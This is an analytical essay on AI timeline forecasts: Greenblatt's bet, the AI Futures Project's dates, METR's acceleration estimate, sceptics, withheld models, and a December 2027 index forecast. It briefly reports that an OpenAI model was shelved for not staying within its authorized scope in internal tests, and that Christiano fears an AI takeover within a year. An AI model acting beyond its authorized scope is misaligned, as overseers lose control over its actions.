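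- It can do nearly all the remote scientific research at any one company or laboratory in most fields.
- It can do the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely.

AI doesn't have to be doing all this work already, because there might not be enough computing power. But if AI systems are obviously incapable of any of it at the start of July 2027, Greenblatt would count the prediction as false.

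Anthropic's confidence is less clear. It wrote "we expect" on its blog, but in its formal submission it wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt assumes Anthropic's probability was about 50%. If so, the failure of Anthropic's prediction would be just under one bit of evidence in Greenblatt's favor (log₂ of 0.94/0.5), and its success would be about three bits in Anthropic's favor (log₂ of 0.5/0.06).

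To avoid waiting until 2027, Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen first. He took the path in *AI 2027* and compressed it to about 60% of its length:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Tasks AI completes more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | a day's work |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | two weeks' work |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | many months' work |
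| December 2026 | | AI automates research engineering |
| February 2027 | | AI automates AI research |
| March 2027 | | powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to resemble the March 2026 row. His main argument was that METR's long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026. He also thought that the last few skills needed for full automation might take a long time to develop, and that advances in automating software engineering large enough to break the trend happen roughly once a decade.

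The evidence since then is mixed. On task length, AI is well behind the path to powerful AI. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of research tasks lasting four to eight hours, while the path required success on most tasks lasting months. Anthropic's agents may differ from OpenAI's, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

AI may be ahead of the path on speed. Greenblatt estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. Lifland and colleagues calculated the same speed-up for Anthropic this autumn. If both estimates are right, AI was helping Anthropic as much as making its engineers ten times faster would, which is twice the speed-up the path required in September.

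Both results can be true if AI helps researchers a lot without finishing long tasks alone. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly assists them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

Greenblatt said in advance that if June 2026 matched the path, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%, still far below 50%. AI has matched the path on speed at most, so 15% seems a reasonable upper limit for someone who accepted his original estimate.

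### Tasks that take weeks

Anthropic also makes a less ambitious forecast that in 2027 AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks, as AdExchanger's *10 Predictions For 2027, Knowing AI Could Upend Them All* (2026) reports. Whether this happens depends on whether the recent trend continues and on which success rate one uses. With the four-month doubling time that Wiblin gives, the time horizon would grow from May's readings to two working weeks (80 hours) around February 2027 at 50% success and around December 2027 at 80%.

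The extrapolation is therefore plausible for tasks like METR's. It says little about everyday research, where agents' time horizons are far shorter.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

In August the AI Futures Project was forecasting when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates the date from coding speed-up, revenue and time horizon.

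The authors gave the speed-up anchor the most weight. In its simplest form, the gain above normal human speed doubles at regular intervals:

$$u(t) - 1 = (u_0 - 1) \times 2^{t/D}$$

Here *u*₀ is today's speed-up and *D* is the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028. If the speed-up in August was only 1.2, the top of METR's measured range, the date moves to about May 2029. The full model is more complicated and allows the doublings to get faster.

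For the revenue anchor, Kokotajlo and colleagues extrapolate the leading company's revenue to the level at which they guess AI could replace its programmers. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. For the time-horizon anchor, they guess the horizon an automated coder would need. In April, they reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his guess from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change brings the date forward by about six months.

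Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him nearly the same answer. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the same person chose the key numbers for all three. The authors say they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

In November they switched to forecasting the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median had been around 2030. After METR's report, they and their co-authors all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Their methods gave these dates:

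| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of tasks at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

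The February date moves later if the model must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

These methods share a weakness because METR's estimate for Anthropic influenced the whole exercise more than any other evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. If the earlier scores were too low, the estimate overstates the acceleration.

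METR also saw no evidence of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

A probability somewhat below 50%, like Zvi's, therefore seems easier to defend than "likely". The researcher Paul Christiano is more worried about the near term. Zvi reports that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months.

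### What sceptics expect

Lunt forecast nearly the reverse for the end of 2027. He expected that AI would not be meaningfully improving itself or outperforming most programmers, and that people would broadly acknowledge that language models had plateaued. He bases this on the models' architecture. GPT-3, for example, had 96 layers, so it could perform only a limited number of steps before producing each token. He thinks models can't make original connections because they lose internal state between tokens, which is the problem neuralese is meant to reduce. In his view, superintelligence won't arrive at all without a different architecture.

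Some of these predictions look doubtful a year before the deadline. Progress has not visibly plateaued, and he also predicted that AI would produce important scientific breakthroughs only by accident. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be hard to call accidental. His prediction that AI won't fully automate AI research is still plausible. Others, such as that models will remain "very stupid", are too vague to score.

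Evidence from ordinary work supports a milder scepticism. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. All six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, fell short of the standard it expects of an employee. A forecaster could expect the index to keep rising quickly and still doubt that AI will replace many employees in 2027.

### Models that exist but that nobody can buy

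In 2026, public models became a less reliable guide for forecasters trying to judge what developers had built. Axios and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and announced a further pause in September. Reuters reported that the company then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

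The interruption to public releases was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A question about whether OpenAI would release any new flagship by the end of the year would have resolved "yes", although one that named GPT-6.1 Astra would have resolved "no".

Companies release some models only to selected customers and keep others internal for a while. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, to approved security customers. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Those models affected METR's result. Anthropic had earlier estimated its acceleration at 1.7, and Zvi explains that including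 newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. He adds that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed.

The effect of a delay is easy to calculate. If the best internal model improves by *r* points a year and the public gets an equally good model *L* years later, then

$$\text{public score} = \text{internal score} - rL.$$

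Suppose *r* is 15 and the delay grows from two months to six during 2027. Internal models gain 15 points, but public models gain only 10. Anyone watching the public index would think that progress had slowed by a third, although the developers had not slowed down.

The Economist expects this gap to widen in 2027, according to a Persian summary, YJC's *تحولات سال ۲۰۲۷ میتواند مسیر آینده این فناوری را تعیین کند*. It suggests some US agencies and companies may get new models before everyone else. It considers a complete halt very unlikely without a catastrophe, because companies and governments don't trust one another to stop, but it thinks American companies might slow training again. It also expects open models to reach Mythos's level by the end of 2027 or sooner. This forecast is cautious, because open models with a six-month lag would already have reached that level.

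Politics could lengthen or shorten the delay. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Dario Amodei, who called for slower development in September, has published a second essay on the legislation he wants. OpenAI has released figures on its models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and proposed using the measure to track and help pace progress. If developers published such figures before releasing a model, outsiders could forecast internal progress directly.

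Deliberate slowdowns also make some forecasts impossible to score. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If companies pause for six months and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, nobody will know whether the forecast would have been right without the pause.

### A forecast for December 2027

We can quantify these possibilities by forecasting the highest Epoch index score of any publicly released model on December 31, 2027, on the present scale. The forecast starts from GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 and was released on September 3, 2026, 1.33 years before that date. If scores grow by 14 to 16 points a year, a range that covers recent estimates, the highest score would be 185 to 187.

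That range is far too narrow because it includes only uncertainty about the past growth rate. On the five benchmarks in AI Digest's 2025 survey, actual gains were between 0.8 and 1.75 times the median forecast gains. A standard deviation of 5 points gives an 80% range of about 180 to 192, or gains of 0.7 to 1.3 times the central estimate. The same ratios would have covered only three of the five benchmark results, but an index that combines many benchmarks should be steadier than any one of them.

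Two other branches start in January 2027, when a model on the trend line would score 171. In the fast branch, a breakthrough or AI's help with research raises growth to 1.9 times the usual 15 points. The factor of 1.9 is METR's estimate for Anthropic and also matches the acceleration in the index after April 2024. In the slow branch, public scores rise half as fast as usual because progress slows or developers hold models back.

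| Branch | Weight | Growth in 2027 | Central score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 55% | 15 points | 186 | 5 |
| Breakthrough or acceleration | 25% | 28.5 points | 199 | 6 |
| Slowdown | 20% | 7.5 points | 178 | 4 |

The weights are judgments. Greenblatt's rate of one breakthrough a decade would suggest about 10% for the fast branch, and the counts of past technical changes suggested about 20% a year. METR's evidence justifies a slightly higher weight. The slow branch gets 20% because developers paused training and withheld models in 2026, but only for weeks or months.

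Combining the branches gives a median of 187, with an 80% range from 177 to 201. The median is almost the same as the simple trend forecast, but the probability of a score above 195 rises from about 4% to 21%. Doubling the weight of the slow branch, and reducing the trend's weight by the same amount, lowers the median only to 184.

The result may still be hard to interpret, because a score of 178 could mean that technical progress had halved, or that it had continued at its usual pace while developers withheld their best models for about six months longer.
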